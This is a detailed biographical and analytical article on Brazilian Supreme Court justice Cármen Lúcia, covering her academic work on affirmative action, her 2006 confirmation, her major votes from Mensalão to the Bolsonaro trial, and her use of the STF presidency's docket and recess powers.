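# Cármen Lúcia: law professor, Supreme Court justice and twice head of Brazil's electoral court

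## Professor and state attorney in Minas Gerais, 1977–2006

Cármen Lúcia Antunes Rocha, born on 19 April 1954 in Montes Claros, in northern Minas Gerais state, is a Brazilian jurist who has sat on the Supreme Federal Court (STF), the country's highest court, since June 2006. Before that she taught constitutional law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais (PUC Minas) and was a career lawyer for the state government. She presided over the STF from 2016 to 2018 and over the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which organises Brazil's elections, in 2012–2013 and again from June 2024 to May 2026. She was the second woman to join the STF and, by June 2026, the only one still serving, according to Correio Braziliense's *Duas décadas de Cármen Lúcia no STF* (2026), a newspaper profile marking her twentieth anniversary on the court. Brazilians usually call her by her two given names.

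### The courts and their presidencies

The STF has eleven justices. It rules on whether laws and official acts comply with the constitution, and it tries senior officials, including members of Congress, for crimes. Two panels of five justices each handle much of the caseload, and the court's president sits on neither. Challenges to a statute normally go to all eleven justices. A justice may also issue an urgent provisional order alone, and senators raised this power with Cármen Lúcia in 2006.

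The president of the republic nominates each justice, who must have notable legal knowledge and an unblemished reputation. The Senate's constitution and justice committee questions the nominee in public and votes, and then the full Senate votes. Confirmation requires the votes of 41 of the 81 senators in a secret ballot, according to Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress. Senators sometimes reject nominees. Itabira Online, a regional news site, reported that they rejected Jorge Messias on the same day that the committee had backed him by 16 votes to 11. Justices serve no fixed term but must retire at 75 (70 until a constitutional amendment in 2015). Cármen Lúcia turns 75 on 19 April 2029.

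The president of the STF also chairs the National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees the administration and discipline of Brazil's courts. The TSE, a separate court, organises elections, writes their detailed rules and judges electoral disputes. It has seven members: three from the STF, two from the Superior Court of Justice (the top court for non-constitutional questions of federal law), and two lawyers whom the president of the republic picks from lists that the STF draws up.

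The presidencies of the STF and the TSE both rotate. STF justices elect their president for two years, and by custom they choose the most senior colleague who has not yet had a turn, usually after a term as vice-president. Cármen Lúcia became vice-president on 10 September 2014 and president on 12 September 2016, according to her fellow justice Rosa Weber's *Manifestação da Ministra Rosa Weber, em nome do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2021). The TSE presidency goes to one of the three STF justices on that court, again by seniority. TSE members serve two-year terms, with at most two in a row, so a justice can leave and return years later, as she did. Holding either presidency is therefore weak evidence of what her colleagues thought of her, and how she used the powers of the office is a better guide.

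### Training, teaching and books

She earned her law degree at PUC Minas in 1977, took a specialist course in business law at Fundação Dom Cabral, a business school, in 1979, and earned a master's in constitutional law at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in 1982. Her dissertation was on the place of municipalities in Brazil's constitutional system.

Sources disagree on whether she then completed a doctorate at the University of São Paulo (USP). Senator Eduardo Azeredo, who reported on her nomination, told his colleagues that she had, according to the transcript of her confirmation hearing, Senado Federal's *Ata da 13ª Reunião Ordinária* (2006). Nobody at the hearing corrected him. According to the Correio Braziliense profile, she started the doctorate but did not finish it, and Weber's list of her degrees ends with the master's. The later version is more credible, and Azeredo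 also got her birthday wrong by five days.

She began teaching at PUC Minas in 1983, rose to full professor and coordinated its constitutional law group. In July 2017, while she was president of the STF, the university announced that she would return to teaching there that August. She also sat on the Brazilian bar association's committee on constitutional studies from 1994 and on a TSE committee on electoral reform in 1995, a decade before she judged electoral cases.

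Publishing under her surname, Rocha (1996) argues in *Ação afirmativa*, an article for the Senate's law journal, that a constitution which only forbids discrimination does not guarantee equality. Nearly every constitution since the Second World War promises equality, she writes, but lawyers had long read the promise as a ban on acting from prejudice. Such a ban covers only new acts that somebody can prove. It leaves in place the distribution of jobs, schooling and political office that older prejudice produced, so people who are equal in law still compete from unequal positions. She accepts the lawyers' maxim that the law should treat equals equally and unequals unequally, but argues that whoever applies it must consider a group's history as well as the current positions of individual candidates.

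She bases the next step of her argument on Article 3 of Brazil's 1988 constitution, which sets out the republic's fundamental objectives. Its verbs, "build", "eradicate", "reduce" and "promote", all call for action. If equality meant only a ban on discrimination, she reasons, the state could never reach those objectives, because the ban would stop new discrimination but leave the effects of past discrimination in place.

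She then points to places where the constitution gives some groups preferential treatment. Article 37 reserves a share of public posts for people with disabilities, and Article 170 provides for favourable treatment of small firms. She reads these as examples of a general principle that Congress is free to apply to other groups. The law for the October 1996 municipal elections required parties to fill at least 20 per cent of their candidate places with women, and critics called the rule unconstitutional. She saw no difference between that quota and the one for disabled people.

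In an example from her own profession, a state holds an examination to fill ten posts for state attorneys, and neither the rules nor any statute sets a quota. A blind candidate comes twelfth, and nobody in the first ten has a disability. She argues that the right exists before the legislature acts on it, so this candidate could obtain one of the ten posts through a *mandado de injunção*, a suit for people who cannot exercise a constitutional right because the legislature has not passed the necessary law.

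She would also limit quotas to minimum percentages that leave most places to open competition, so that they do not create new discrimination against the majority.

Her argument is weakest where it infers a general permission from particular quotas. One could just as well infer that the drafters of the 1988 constitution meant to allow only the exceptions they listed. Her best reply is Article 3, whose objectives cover far more people than the groups with a quota. She also replies that men's astonishment at the women's quota proves their prejudice, which may be true but does not answer the legal objection. Her choice of American material is one-sided. From the 1978 *Bakke* case, about a California medical school that reserved places for minority applicants, she quotes Justices Brennan and Blackmun, who would have upheld the reserved places. The majority struck them down, though it let universities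 consider race.

Later Brazilian writers on quotas quoted the article, and as a justice she used its distinction between equality on paper and active "equalisation" (*igualação*) in her votes.

Most of her books are about public administration. Câmara Municipal de Belo Horizonte's *Ministra do STF recebe Diploma de Cidadania Honorária*, a city council notice, credits her with seven law books. Azeredo singled out two, one on the constitutional principles that govern public administration and one on those that govern civil servants. Both concern Article 37, which binds every public body to principles such as legality, impersonality and openness. She also wrote *República e Federação no Brasil* (1997), on federalism. The one book of hers that the court's library listed in Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Mulheres no direito constitucional* (2024), a bibliography of women's writing on constitutional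 law, is *Direitos de (para) todos*, a shorter work on rights.

She summarized her position on both subjects for senators in 2006. She said Brazil had enough laws and needed to apply the principles already in Article 37. Debates about the federation, she said, focused too much on how taxes were divided, when administration also needed to follow the differing needs of each community. She told the senators that the 1998 reform of public administration had left the principles of Article 37 unchanged, which was not quite right, since the reform had added efficiency.

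### State attorney

A state attorney (*procurador do Estado*) is a lawyer for the state government. State attorneys defend the state against lawsuits by taxpayers, contractors or civil servants, pursue debts owed to it, and advise the governor and the departments on whether planned contracts, decrees and bills are lawful. They do not prosecute crimes, which a separate institution with a similar name handles. At Cármen Lúcia's hearing, a senator confused the two and praised her time as a public prosecutor.

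She became a state attorney by public examination in 1983, the year she started teaching, and stayed in the career until 2006. She headed the state's legal advisory office under Governor Azeredo, who later reported on her Supreme Court nomination. His successor and rival, Itamar Franco, a former president of Brazil, made her attorney general, the head of the service, in 2001–2002. Senator Arthur Virgílio joked at her nomination hearing that she had managed to put Franco and Azeredo in the same boat. Both men promoted her despite their rivalry, which suggests that they saw her as a lawyer for the state rather than for a faction.

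The attorney general is the state's chief counsel in court and has the last word on its legal opinions, subject to the governor. There is little information about how she used the post. Weber and the Correio Braziliense give the dates but name no case she argued or opinion she signed. Describing her time in the post, she told senators that she had wanted her office to have glass walls so that people in the street could see whom she met and what she did.

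### The 2006 appointment

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, of the Workers' Party (PT), chose Cármen Lúcia to fill the vacancy left by Justice Nelson Jobim's retirement. The Senate acted quickly. Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 135, de 2006* (2006), the official log of the nomination, records that the nomination message arrived on 12 May. Azeredo received the file on 15 May and delivered his report the next day, and the committee held its hearing on 17 May.

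The hearing lasted a little over two hours. The later nominees Edson Fachin and Alexandre de Moraes faced the committee for 12 and 11 hours, and each received seven votes against, by the count of Congresso em Foco. Her hearing was friendlier. Several senators asked nothing, and some predicted a unanimous vote before she had answered the first hard question. Virgílio, an opposition senator and fierce critic of Lula, said that the president appointed badly everywhere except at the STF. Another opposition senator, Demóstenes Torres, mentioned that some aides worried about her closeness to the PT, but he dismissed the worry. Sibá Machado, a PT senator, recalled that she had worked with the party's legal advisers, and Eduardo Suplicy, also of the PT, said that she was not a member.

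That same week, a prison gang had set off a wave of attacks and prison revolts in São Paulo that left dozens dead. Suplicy asked whether the state government had been right to let a lawyer talk to the gang's leader in his cell. Cármen Lúcia declined to say, replying that she did not have the facts and that such a choice belonged to the administrator. A judge should step in only if someone's rights had been harmed, she said, but whatever the government did, it had to do openly. When Ideli Salvatti asked how to stop prisoners from giving orders to people outside, Cármen Lúcia similarly answered that this was a political judgement.

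She was more forthcoming about the courts. Ramez Tebet complained that a single judge could halt a public works project or an entire administrative process with a provisional order, which then went months without a final ruling. She agreed that collective decisions were safer, including for the judge, and supported a proposal to require them as long as one judge could still act in an emergency or during recess. She suggested that a panel might make these decisions instead of the full court. José Agripino objected to STF orders that stopped congressional inquiries from hearing witnesses and wanted the court to negotiate with Congress before intervening, but she did not address this.

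Edison Lobão asked whether the 2004 judicial reform would fix the slowness of the courts. Cármen Lúcia thought the reform had changed more than most of her academic colleagues believed and deserved time to work. But she also said that justice that comes late has failed, and that Brazil had one judge for more than 20,000 people, while Germany had one for every 3,000 and considered itself in crisis.

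Machado asked whether it was time for minimum shares of women in all three branches of government. Cármen Lúcia answered that she had been among the first in Brazil to write about affirmative action, in 1993, but that the country should put its effort into education until it no longer needed quotas. Her emphasis was different in the 1996 article, which describes affirmative action as the essential content of equality and gives no end date. The two positions are consistent if quotas are a remedy for a past wrong and should be phased out as that wrong is corrected. Still, a senator who knew only what she said at the hearing would have thought her a more reluctant supporter than she was.

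Newspapers quoted one line from her reply to Pedro Simon, who had asked whether Brazil needed more laws or more courage. She said that no one would find her with her arms crossed, not even dead.

All 23 committee members who voted supported her, which the chairman, Antonio Carlos Magalhães, called extremely rare. On 24 May the full Senate approved her by 55 votes to 1, with no abstentions and 14 votes to spare. The government published the appointment two days later, and she took office on 21 June 2006, joining Ellen Gracie, the first woman on the court and by then its president.

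## Deciding cases at the Supreme Federal Court since 2006

In most STF cases, a computer draw selects one justice as rapporteur, who assembles the file, rules on urgent requests and writes the first opinion. The rapporteur may also call a public hearing to take evidence from experts and interested groups. The rapporteur votes first, followed by the other justices from newest to most senior, with the president last. Each may give separate reasons. Any justice may change their vote until the president announces the result.

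A justice can halt the voting with a *pedido de vista*, a request for more time to study the file. These requests used to hold up cases for years. The limit is now 90 days from the publication of the session's minutes, according to Correio do Povo's *Entenda como funciona o pedido de vista no STF*.

### Used tyres, stem cells and equality

Cármen Lúcia's first big case as rapporteur, ADPF 101, was about imports of used tyres. Brazil had banned these imports, but lower-court judges kept granting exceptions to companies that retreaded the tyres. In 2006 Lula's government asked the STF to rule that the exceptions violated the constitution. Old tyres collect rainwater, where dengue-carrying mosquitoes breed, and give off toxic smoke when they burn. The importers argued that the ban came from ministry regulations rather than a statute and restricted their freedom to do business.

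She sided with the government, finding that the imports violated the constitutional rights to health and to a balanced environment. In June 2009 the court agreed with her, with only Justice Marco Aurélio dissenting. The ruling did not affect final judgments that had already been fully carried out, so companies that had won their cases and finished importing faced no consequences.

Cármen Lúcia held a public hearing in this case in June 2008. Weber mistakenly described it as the court's first in her 2021 tribute. Justice Carlos Ayres Britto had held the first in April 2007, in the case on embryonic stem-cell research (ADI 3510). In that case, Cármen Lúcia voted with the 6–5 majority that upheld the law allowing the research. She said in court that the constitution was her bible and Brazil her only religion.

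Cármen Lúcia drew on her academic work on equality in a 2012 case (ADC 19) on the Maria da Penha Law, a 2006 statute against domestic violence. The court had to decide whether a law could protect women specifically when the constitution declares men and women equal. All the justices who voted upheld the law. She argued, again in terms of *igualação*, that such laws remain necessary as long as the violence continues. She had made a similar argument to senators about quotas in 2006. She added that women on the Supreme Court also met prejudice, though less than other women did. Someone who did not know who she was had once complained to her that the court now had "even a woman" on it.

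### Politicians on trial

The Mensalão trial of 2012 concerned payments that officials of Lula's party, the PT, had arranged for members of Congress in return for support. Cármen Lúcia voted to convict Lula's former chief of staff José Dirceu, former PT president José Genoino and former PT treasurer Delúbio Soares of corruption, but to acquit all three of forming a criminal gang. In *Confira trajetória e como votou Cármen Lúcia*, the conservative newspaper Gazeta do Povo's review of her votes, Freitas (2026) counts 13 defendants whom she would have cleared of the gang charge.

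She shared Rosa Weber's view that a gang is a lasting association that exists to commit crimes and so threatens public peace, while people who only commit particular crimes together are accomplices. The court rejected this view by 6 votes to 4 in the case of the three PT leaders. Four votes to acquit were the minimum for a further appeal under the court's rules. Cármen Lúcia voted against hearing such appeals at all, but lost. In February 2014, after two new justices had joined, the court cleared the three men of the gang charge by 6 votes to 5, with her in the majority.

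Her most disputed change of vote came in Lava Jato, the corruption investigation that began in 2014 around the state oil company Petrobras. Sergio Moro, the judge who ran its main cases, convicted Lula in 2017 over a beachfront apartment. Lula's lawyers asked the STF to declare Moro biased. In December 2018 Cármen Lúcia, then on the Second Panel, voted against them. Justice Gilmar Mendes then asked for more time, which delayed the case for more than two years. When the panel finished voting in March 2021, she changed her vote, giving Lula a 3–2 victory instead of a defeat. The full court let the ruling stand 7–4 that June.

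Cármen Lúcia pointed to new evidence. According to Freitas, she relied on the facts that Moro had sent police to bring Lula in for questioning by force, allowed wiretaps on Lula's lawyers and released recordings of his calls, as well as on the plea-bargain testimony of Antonio Palocci, a former minister. She limited the finding of bias to Lula's own case, so that other people whom Moro had convicted could not simply rely on it.

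All of these things were already public when she first voted. The forced questioning, the wiretaps and the recordings date from 2016, and Moro released Palocci's testimony shortly before the October 2018 election. Her later vote makes more sense as a new judgement about what the facts amounted to together, perhaps with better documents in the file, than as a response to new facts. That is a legitimate reason to change a vote while a case is open.

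Freitas has a less kind explanation, which is that Cármen Lúcia was tough on defendants while Lava Jato was popular and began to support their rights once it was not. The timing fits, but her vote on imprisonment before the final appeal does not, because she kept the tougher position in 2019 even as the court abandoned it. If she had only been following the decline of Lava Jato, she would have changed her position on both questions.

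By September 2025 she was on the First Panel, which tried Jair Bolsonaro, the president from 2019 to 2022, and seven associates for plotting to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election. He was already barred from running for office by a 2023 electoral-court ruling that she had joined. She cast the deciding third vote to convict him. She concluded that the prosecution had proved that a group he led carried out a step-by-step plan to attack democratic institutions and prevent a change of government. The panel convicted him 4–1 and sentenced him to 27 years and three months.

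Justice Luiz Fux dissented, arguing that the STF had no jurisdiction over people who no longer held office, and that the evidence showed at most talk and preparation by Bolsonaro, not an attempted coup. Cármen Lúcia answered the second point by reading the events as one course of conduct, from the attacks on the voting machines to the riot of 8 January 2023. Much of their disagreement is about whether that reading is right. Congress has since changed how judges calculate sentences in such cases, and Justice Alexandre de Moraes scheduled an online vote on the new law's validity for 4 December 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *Moraes pauta julgamento da Lei da Dosimetria* (2026).

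### Free expression, 2015–2025

Critics who accuse Cármen Lúcia of reversing herself usually begin with her opinion on unauthorised biographies (ADI 4815). The Civil Code of 2002 let people block writings about themselves, and judges had used it to take books off sale. In the best-known case, a publisher withdrew a biography of the singer Roberto Carlos in 2007. Book publishers asked the STF to stop the Code from being used this way.

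As rapporteur, she reasoned that the constitution forbids censorship by private persons as well as by the state, and that an ordinary statute cannot reintroduce it. She considered a rule requiring biographers to get their subject's consent before publishing to be private censorship. People whom a book defames, or whose privacy it invades, can still seek damages or a right of reply after publication. She quoted a children's retort, "cala a boca já morreu", roughly "shut up is dead". All nine justices who voted in June 2015 agreed with her. Since then, biographers have not needed consent from their subjects or the subjects' families.

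Five years later she voted to keep the court's "fake news" inquiry. Dias Toffoli, then the STF's president, had opened it in March 2019 without a request from prosecutors, to investigate false news, threats and slander against the justices. He skipped the usual draw and chose Moraes to run it. Supremo Tribunal Federal's *INQUÉRITO 4.781 DISTRITO FEDERAL* (2026), which reviews the inquiry's history, records that within a month Moraes had ordered a news site and a magazine to take down an article about one of the justices. The prosecutor general asked him to close the inquiry, and he refused. He later ordered searches, opened bank records and blocked social media accounts.

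In June 2020 the court upheld the inquiry by 10 votes to 1. Cármen Lúcia said that free expression could not be a "screen" for crime and impunity. The majority required that prosecutors be able to follow the inquiry, and excluded journalism and personal posts from it unless they were part of a financed mass campaign.

Her reason is compatible with her 2015 biographies opinion, because threats are crimes and nothing in that opinion protects people from punishment for what they have already said. The orders Moraes issued are harder to reconcile with it, because blocking an account prevents its owner from publishing new posts. The justices were also the alleged victims, the investigators and the judges. Freitas notes that she supported later measures in related cases, including convictions of Daniel Silveira, a congressman who had threatened members of the court.

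The fake news inquiry continued after the emergency that had justified it was over. Edson Fachin, the STF's president since 2025, took it away from Moraes in September 2026 (Schreiber, *Fachin marca data para STF decidir sobre 'guerra'*, BBC News Brasil, 2026). He closed it on 9 November, after prosecutors said it had exhausted its purpose (Maia, *Edson Fachin arquiva inquérito das fake news*, 2026). By then the file ran to 57 volumes. The cases that grew out of it continue (Brasil de Fato, *STF*, 2026).

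The 2022 vote on a documentary is the strongest evidence for a reversal. The conservative production company Brasil Paralelo planned to release the film, about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro, in the last days of his presidential runoff against Lula. A judge of the electoral court, the TSE, ordered the company to wait until the day after the election. None of the TSE's judges had seen the film when they upheld the order by 4 votes to 3. Cármen Lúcia was in the majority, so her vote was decisive.

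She said Brazil could not allow censorship to return under any pretext, but that this was a specific and exceptional situation. In her view, the order protected voters' right to a clean election and would last only until 31 October, and the court should lift it at once if it turned out to be censorship.

Her best argument is that a court can compensate someone for a defamatory book but has no good way of giving voters back the choice they would have made without a false film. This is a reason to censor, but it does not show that the order wasn't censorship. The argument also requires a judge to guess that a film will be false before anyone has watched it, which her 2015 opinion ruled out. Her later vote would have been easier to defend if she had written in 2015 that elections might be an exception. Three of the seven judges thought the order went too far, which suggests that another decision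 was possible even under the pressure of the moment.

In June 2025 the STF decided when internet platforms must pay for harm caused by users' posts. Under a 2014 law, platforms were generally liable only if they ignored a court order to remove a post. The court ruled 8 to 3 that this rule was insufficient. Platforms now risk liability if they leave illegal content up after a private complaint, although for defamation and similar offences the complainant still needs a court order. For the most serious content, such as child abuse or incitement to a coup, platforms must act without waiting for a complaint and are liable for systematic failures.

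Cármen Lúcia voted with the majority. She repeated that the constitution prohibits censorship, and said that Brazil could not have 213 million "little sovereign tyrants" online, a number equal to its population. Opponents took the phrase as contempt for ordinary speakers. Her vote departed less from her earlier position than the phrase did. She had favoured liability after publication in 2015, and keeping the court order requirement for defamation protects the sort of writing at issue in the biographies case. The main concern is that companies will delete lawful posts too, because they may have to pay for leaving a post up but pay nothing for deleting it. She had little reason to consider this in her biographies opinion, since authors and publishers have their own reasons to defend a book.

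So the charge that she reversed herself is right about the documentary, partly right about the inquiry and mostly wrong about the platforms.

### The crisis of 2026

In February 2026 Fachin named Cármen Lúcia rapporteur for a proposed code of ethics for the justices. On 18 August the First Panel elected her president for a term starting on 30 September, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Cármen Lúcia é eleita presidente da 1ª Turma do STF* (2026). The post rotates, and she first held it in 2011. The president sets the panel's agenda and runs its sessions but has one vote, like the other members.

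Between the election and the start of her term, the court went through a severe crisis. Daniel Vorcaro, the former owner of Banco Master, was in custody on accusations of fraud worth billions. On 1 September Justice André Mendonça, who oversaw the case, made public a federal police report that linked Vorcaro to Moraes. Moraes, Mendonça and Justice Flávio Dino then issued conflicting orders for days. Fachin took over the Moraes case himself and called an extraordinary session for 15 September, limited to deciding whether to investigate Moraes or shelve the matter. He postponed a second case, on alleged abuses by Mendonça, until 23 September, as Terra's *Fachin limita julgamento de terça à relação Moraes-Vorcaro e assume relatoria* (2026) reported.

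Observers saw two hostile camps and expected Cármen Lúcia and Fachin to decide between them. But Schreiber (2026), in *Por que Cármen Lúcia e Fachin devem ser cruciais*, cautioned that the justices' past positions were much less clearly divided.

The court spent the session on Gilmar Mendes's proposal to judge the Moraes and Mendonça cases together and did not reach the main question. *Por que Moraes votou no processo* (Pires, 2026) points to this narrow scope in discussing why Moraes could vote in a case about himself. Mendonça also voted. After a shouting match between Mendonça and Mendes, Dino asked for more time.

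After five hours of silence, Cármen Lúcia told the session that she was sad, and "even a little ashamed", to see the court at the centre of national attention less than a month before an election. She said the court had caused a "civic malaise", even though the judiciary exists to calm people. Megre (2026) reported in *Cármen Lúcia fala em 'mal-estar cívico' e pede desculpa* that she thought she should perhaps have done more to promote rigour and calm. She apologised to the Brazilian people and to Fachin, and voted to keep the two cases apart.

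News outlets disagreed about the vote count. Meio News' *Dino pede vista durante voto de Cármen Lúcia* (2026) reported a 4–4 tie. Crítica's *Flávio Dino pede vista de julgamento sobre Moraes e Mendonça* (2026) reported 4–3 for separate judgments, with Fachin, Fux, Cármen Lúcia and Mendonça in favour and Cristiano Zanin, Moraes and Mendes against. The 4–4 count includes Dino, who favoured joining the cases but asked the court not to count his position yet. The 4–3 count is therefore better, though it was still provisional.

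Her vote would have let the court deal with Moraes without waiting for the Mendonça case. It does not show whether she would have voted to investigate Moraes. Dino's allies expected him to return the case after the presidential runoff in late October, and Jornal de Brasília's *Dino deve devolver relatório sobre Moraes a julgamento após 2º turno* (2026) put his deadline in December. The 90-day period ends on 14 December if counted from the session.

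The public received the apology better than commentators did. Freitas found irony on both left and right and few people willing to forgive her. But Amorim (2026), in *Cármen Lúcia entre aplausos de fora e ressalvas por dentro*, reports that she was the only justice with more positive than negative ratings in an Atlas/Estadão poll taken after the session. Leading law firms in Brasília told him she was correct, rigorous and independent. Others complained of political judgements and said she tended to give appointments to lawyers she knew through friends. Fellow justices who disliked her said she acted to win public approval.

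These last critics are anonymous, and Amorim gives no checkable examples. Her votes only partly support their criticism. She certainly made the 2015 retort and the 2026 apology to be quoted, but voting in 2012 to acquit unpopular politicians of running a gang could win her little public approval.

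## Presiding over the Supreme Federal Court, 2016–2018

Cármen Lúcia became president of the STF in September 2016. Lula and President Michel Temer both attended the ceremony, their first public appearance together since their parties split and Congress removed Lula's successor, Dilma Rousseff, according to Congresso em Foco. Over the next two years, Cármen Lúcia made decisions that went against both men.

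The president of the STF has powers that no colleague shares. She votes last, chairs the CNJ, chooses which cases the full court hears in person and when, decides urgent requests during recess, and sometimes stands in for the President of the Republic. Legal scholars have often compared the STF to eleven islands because its justices so often act alone. Esteves (2020), in *Onze ilhas ou uma ilha e dez ilhéus*, argues that the court is closer to one island and ten islets.

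### Recess decisions

When the court is in recess, its president can decide urgent requests in any justice's case. Recesses total more than two months a year, so the president has this power for at least a sixth of the time, as Esteves points out.

Cármen Lúcia made her first major use of this power after Justice Teori Zavascki died in a plane crash on 19 January 2017. He was the STF's rapporteur for Lava Jato and had been about to approve plea agreements with 77 current and former executives of Odebrecht, a construction company. Such agreements have no legal force until a judge approves them. The judge checks that the terms are lawful and that nobody coerced the informants, but does not decide whether their testimony is true.

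Pontes (2017) reported that on 24 January she let Zavascki's assistant judges resume interviewing the executives. Rodrigo Janot, the prosecutor general, asked her that day to treat the agreements as urgent. The interviews ended on 27 January, and she approved all 77 agreements on 30 January, just before the recess ended. Richter (2017) reported that she gave Janot the testimony the same day. She kept it secret, although Benites (2017) noted that she could in theory have released it. Judges usually wait for prosecutors to request this, and Janot had not yet done so.

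Under the court's rules, a justice's successor normally inherits the cases. Temer would choose Zavascki's successor, and leaked Odebrecht testimony had already named Temer and some of his ministers. Cármen Lúcia avoided the delay of waiting for an appointment by letting Edson Fachin move to Zavascki's old panel, and on 2 February a computer draw among its members gave Fachin the Lava Jato cases. By March, Janot had asked him to open 83 inquiries based on the agreements, according to Congresso em Foco.

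Her next important recess decision went directly against Temer. Brazilian presidents traditionally issue a general pardon at Christmas for prisoners who meet certain conditions. Temer's 2017 decree freed people convicted of non-violent crimes after they had served a fifth of their sentence, whatever its length. The previous year's decree had required at least a quarter and had excluded sentences above 12 years. The new terms also cancelled fines and could benefit people convicted of corruption. Raquel Dodge, who had succeeded Janot, challenged the decree, and on 28 December Cármen Lúcia suspended the disputed parts. She reasoned that a pardon serves humanitarian ends and that a president may not use it to excuse crime.

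Justice Luís Roberto Barroso, the rapporteur, kept most of the suspension in place after the recess. In May 2019 the full court upheld the whole decree by 7 votes to 4, ruling that the constitution leaves the terms of a pardon to the president. Cármen Lúcia was in the minority, but she had good reason to act quickly, because the decree was already in force and courts cannot easily send pardoned people back to prison.

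She had less reason to hurry in July 2018. On 13 July the national bar association challenged a regulator's new health insurance rules, which would not take effect for about six months. A computer draw made Celso de Mello the rapporteur. She suspended the rules on 16 July, the day before he was due to begin a two-day stint standing in for her as the STF's president. Esteves uses this case to show how a president can bypass a rapporteur. The regulator withdrew the rules later that month, so the full court never reviewed her decision. Ricardo Lewandowski had bypassed her in much the same way during the recess of December 2014, when he decided an urgent request in a case for which she was rapporteur, about a public list of employers caught using slave labour.

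### Two conflicts with Congress

On 5 December 2016, Justice Marco Aurélio provisionally removed the Senate's president, Renan Calheiros. The STF had just put Calheiros on trial for embezzlement, and he was second in line to replace Temer, who had no vice-president. The constitution suspends a president of the republic who faces criminal trial at the STF. The Senate's leadership openly refused to comply with the order until the full court had ruled.

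Cármen Lúcia put the matter before the full court two days later. The court voted 6 to 3, with her in the majority, to let Calheiros keep leading the Senate but bar him from standing in for Temer as president of the republic. The compromise dealt with the constitutional problem, but it also gave senators who had ignored a court order most of what they wanted.

The second conflict was about who makes the final decision when the STF restricts a member of Congress. In September 2017 the First Panel suspended Senator Aécio Neves, whom prosecutors accused of taking bribes, and ordered him to stay home at night. The Senate prepared to vote on whether to obey. Cármen Lúcia then scheduled a case on the general question for 11 October, and the Senate put off its vote until after the ruling.

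The justices agreed by a majority that the court could impose such measures. They split 5–5 on whether Congress must approve those that interfere with a member's work, and she broke the tie in favour of Congress. Her explanation was so confusing that the justices then had to work out what they had decided. Under the ruling, the court must send such an order within 24 hours to the member's house, which can overturn it. Six days later the Senate restored Neves by 44 votes to 26.

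The constitution already let Congress decide whether an arrested member should stay in custody, and the majority extended that protection to lesser restrictions. In May 2016, Cármen Lúcia had joined a unanimous decision to suspend the speaker of the lower house, Eduardo Cunha, without asking its members. The 2017 ruling made it much harder for the court to suspend a legislator that way again.

### Prison before the final appeal

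Setting the docket is the president's most important power. The court's rules say that the president directs the full court's sessions, but they do not clearly grant this power. The court's secretary-general used to draw up the list of cases, Esteves writes, until Nelson Jobim, president from 2004 to 2006, began grouping them by theme. Many more cases are ready than the full court can hear, so leaving one off the list can delay it indefinitely. A president has less power to get a case decided, because the rapporteur must first declare it ready and a request for more time can still halt the vote.

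Cármen Lúcia began publishing the docket a month ahead, so that lawyers and justices could prepare. In March 2018 she told her colleagues that the court had kept to it 85 per cent of the time. By then the justices were arguing about cases she refused to schedule.

These cases concerned when a convicted person should go to prison. Under the constitution, nobody is guilty until their conviction is final, and appeals can pass through several courts and take years. In 2009 the STF ruled that people could stay free until their conviction was final. In February 2016 it reversed itself and allowed prison once an appeal court had upheld a conviction. Cármen Lúcia supported early imprisonment both times. The change helped Lava Jato, because defendants had more reason to make plea agreements if they expected to go to prison soon.

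A political party and the bar association asked the STF for a general ruling against early imprisonment. In October 2016 the court voted 6 to 5 against suspending the practice while it considered their cases, with Cármen Lúcia casting the deciding vote. In November it confirmed early imprisonment in a separate case whose result bound lower courts. According to *O jogo da pauta no STF*, Trigueiro's 2022 doctoral thesis about Cármen Lúcia's use of the docket, she and Gilmar Mendes had proposed making the October ruling final. Marco Aurélio, the rapporteur, refused, so the general cases remained open.

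He declared them ready in December 2017. By then Mendes had changed his mind and, like Dias Toffoli, wanted defendants to stay free at least until the Superior Court of Justice had ruled. There was probably no longer a majority for early imprisonment. In January 2018 an appeal court upheld Lula's conviction, and a new general ruling could have kept him out of prison.

Cármen Lúcia said that the court had settled the question in 2016 and that she would not give in to pressure. Newspapers reported that she said reopening it because of Lula would diminish the court, though she later complained that they had taken the remark out of context. She also pointed out that 211 other constitutional cases with urgent requests were waiting.

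Marco Aurélio planned to ask the full court to schedule the cases over her objection, which no justice had tried before. Celso de Mello, the longest-serving justice, persuaded him to wait for an informal meeting on 20 March. Cármen Lúcia was supposed to invite everyone but never did. Celso de Mello advised her to hear the general cases first, so that the court could settle the legal question without a particular politician in mind. Instead, she announced on 21 March that the court would hear Lula's own habeas corpus petition the next day. The petition asked the court to protect him from imprisonment. She said such requests take priority under the court's rules because a person's liberty is at stake.

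On 4 April the court refused Lula's request by 6 votes to 5, with Cármen Lúcia again breaking a tie. The outcome depended on Rosa Weber, who opposed early imprisonment but voted against Lula. Weber reasoned that she should follow the court's precedent in an individual case and reconsider it only in the general cases. Lula went to prison three days later.

Marco Aurélio told Cármen Lúcia during the session that her strategy had won. Weber and the five justices who had voted for Lula would have formed a majority against early imprisonment in the general cases. Mendes argued that the order of the cases should not matter, because the full court could change its precedent in a habeas corpus case, as it had done in 2016. But Weber would not do so, which made the order decisive.

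Trigueiro concludes that Cármen Lúcia acted strategically to keep the law stable, protect the court's reputation and preserve a result she agreed with. She stated the first two reasons publicly, and he inferred the third from her earlier votes and her support for Lava Jato. He interviewed two justices, a journalist and a prosecutor, but not Cármen Lúcia herself. The journalist, Felipe Recondo, suspected that Weber had disclosed her own vote to Cármen Lúcia in advance, but he could not confirm it. Trigueiro found no evidence that Cármen Lúcia meant to help any candidate in that year's presidential election.

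The prosecutor Luana Vargas Macedo defended Cármen Lúcia, telling Trigueiro that nothing had changed since 2016 except some justices' minds, so scheduling the general cases would have been a favour to Lula. This is a good argument against reopening a settled question, but it was weaker after 4 April, when everyone knew that most of the justices rejected the rule, yet courts had to go on applying it to people other than Lula. Macedo's defence also fits poorly with the Neves case, in which Cármen Lúcia had scheduled a general question because one senator's future depended on it. The best distinction between the two is that the court had not already settled the question in the Neves case.

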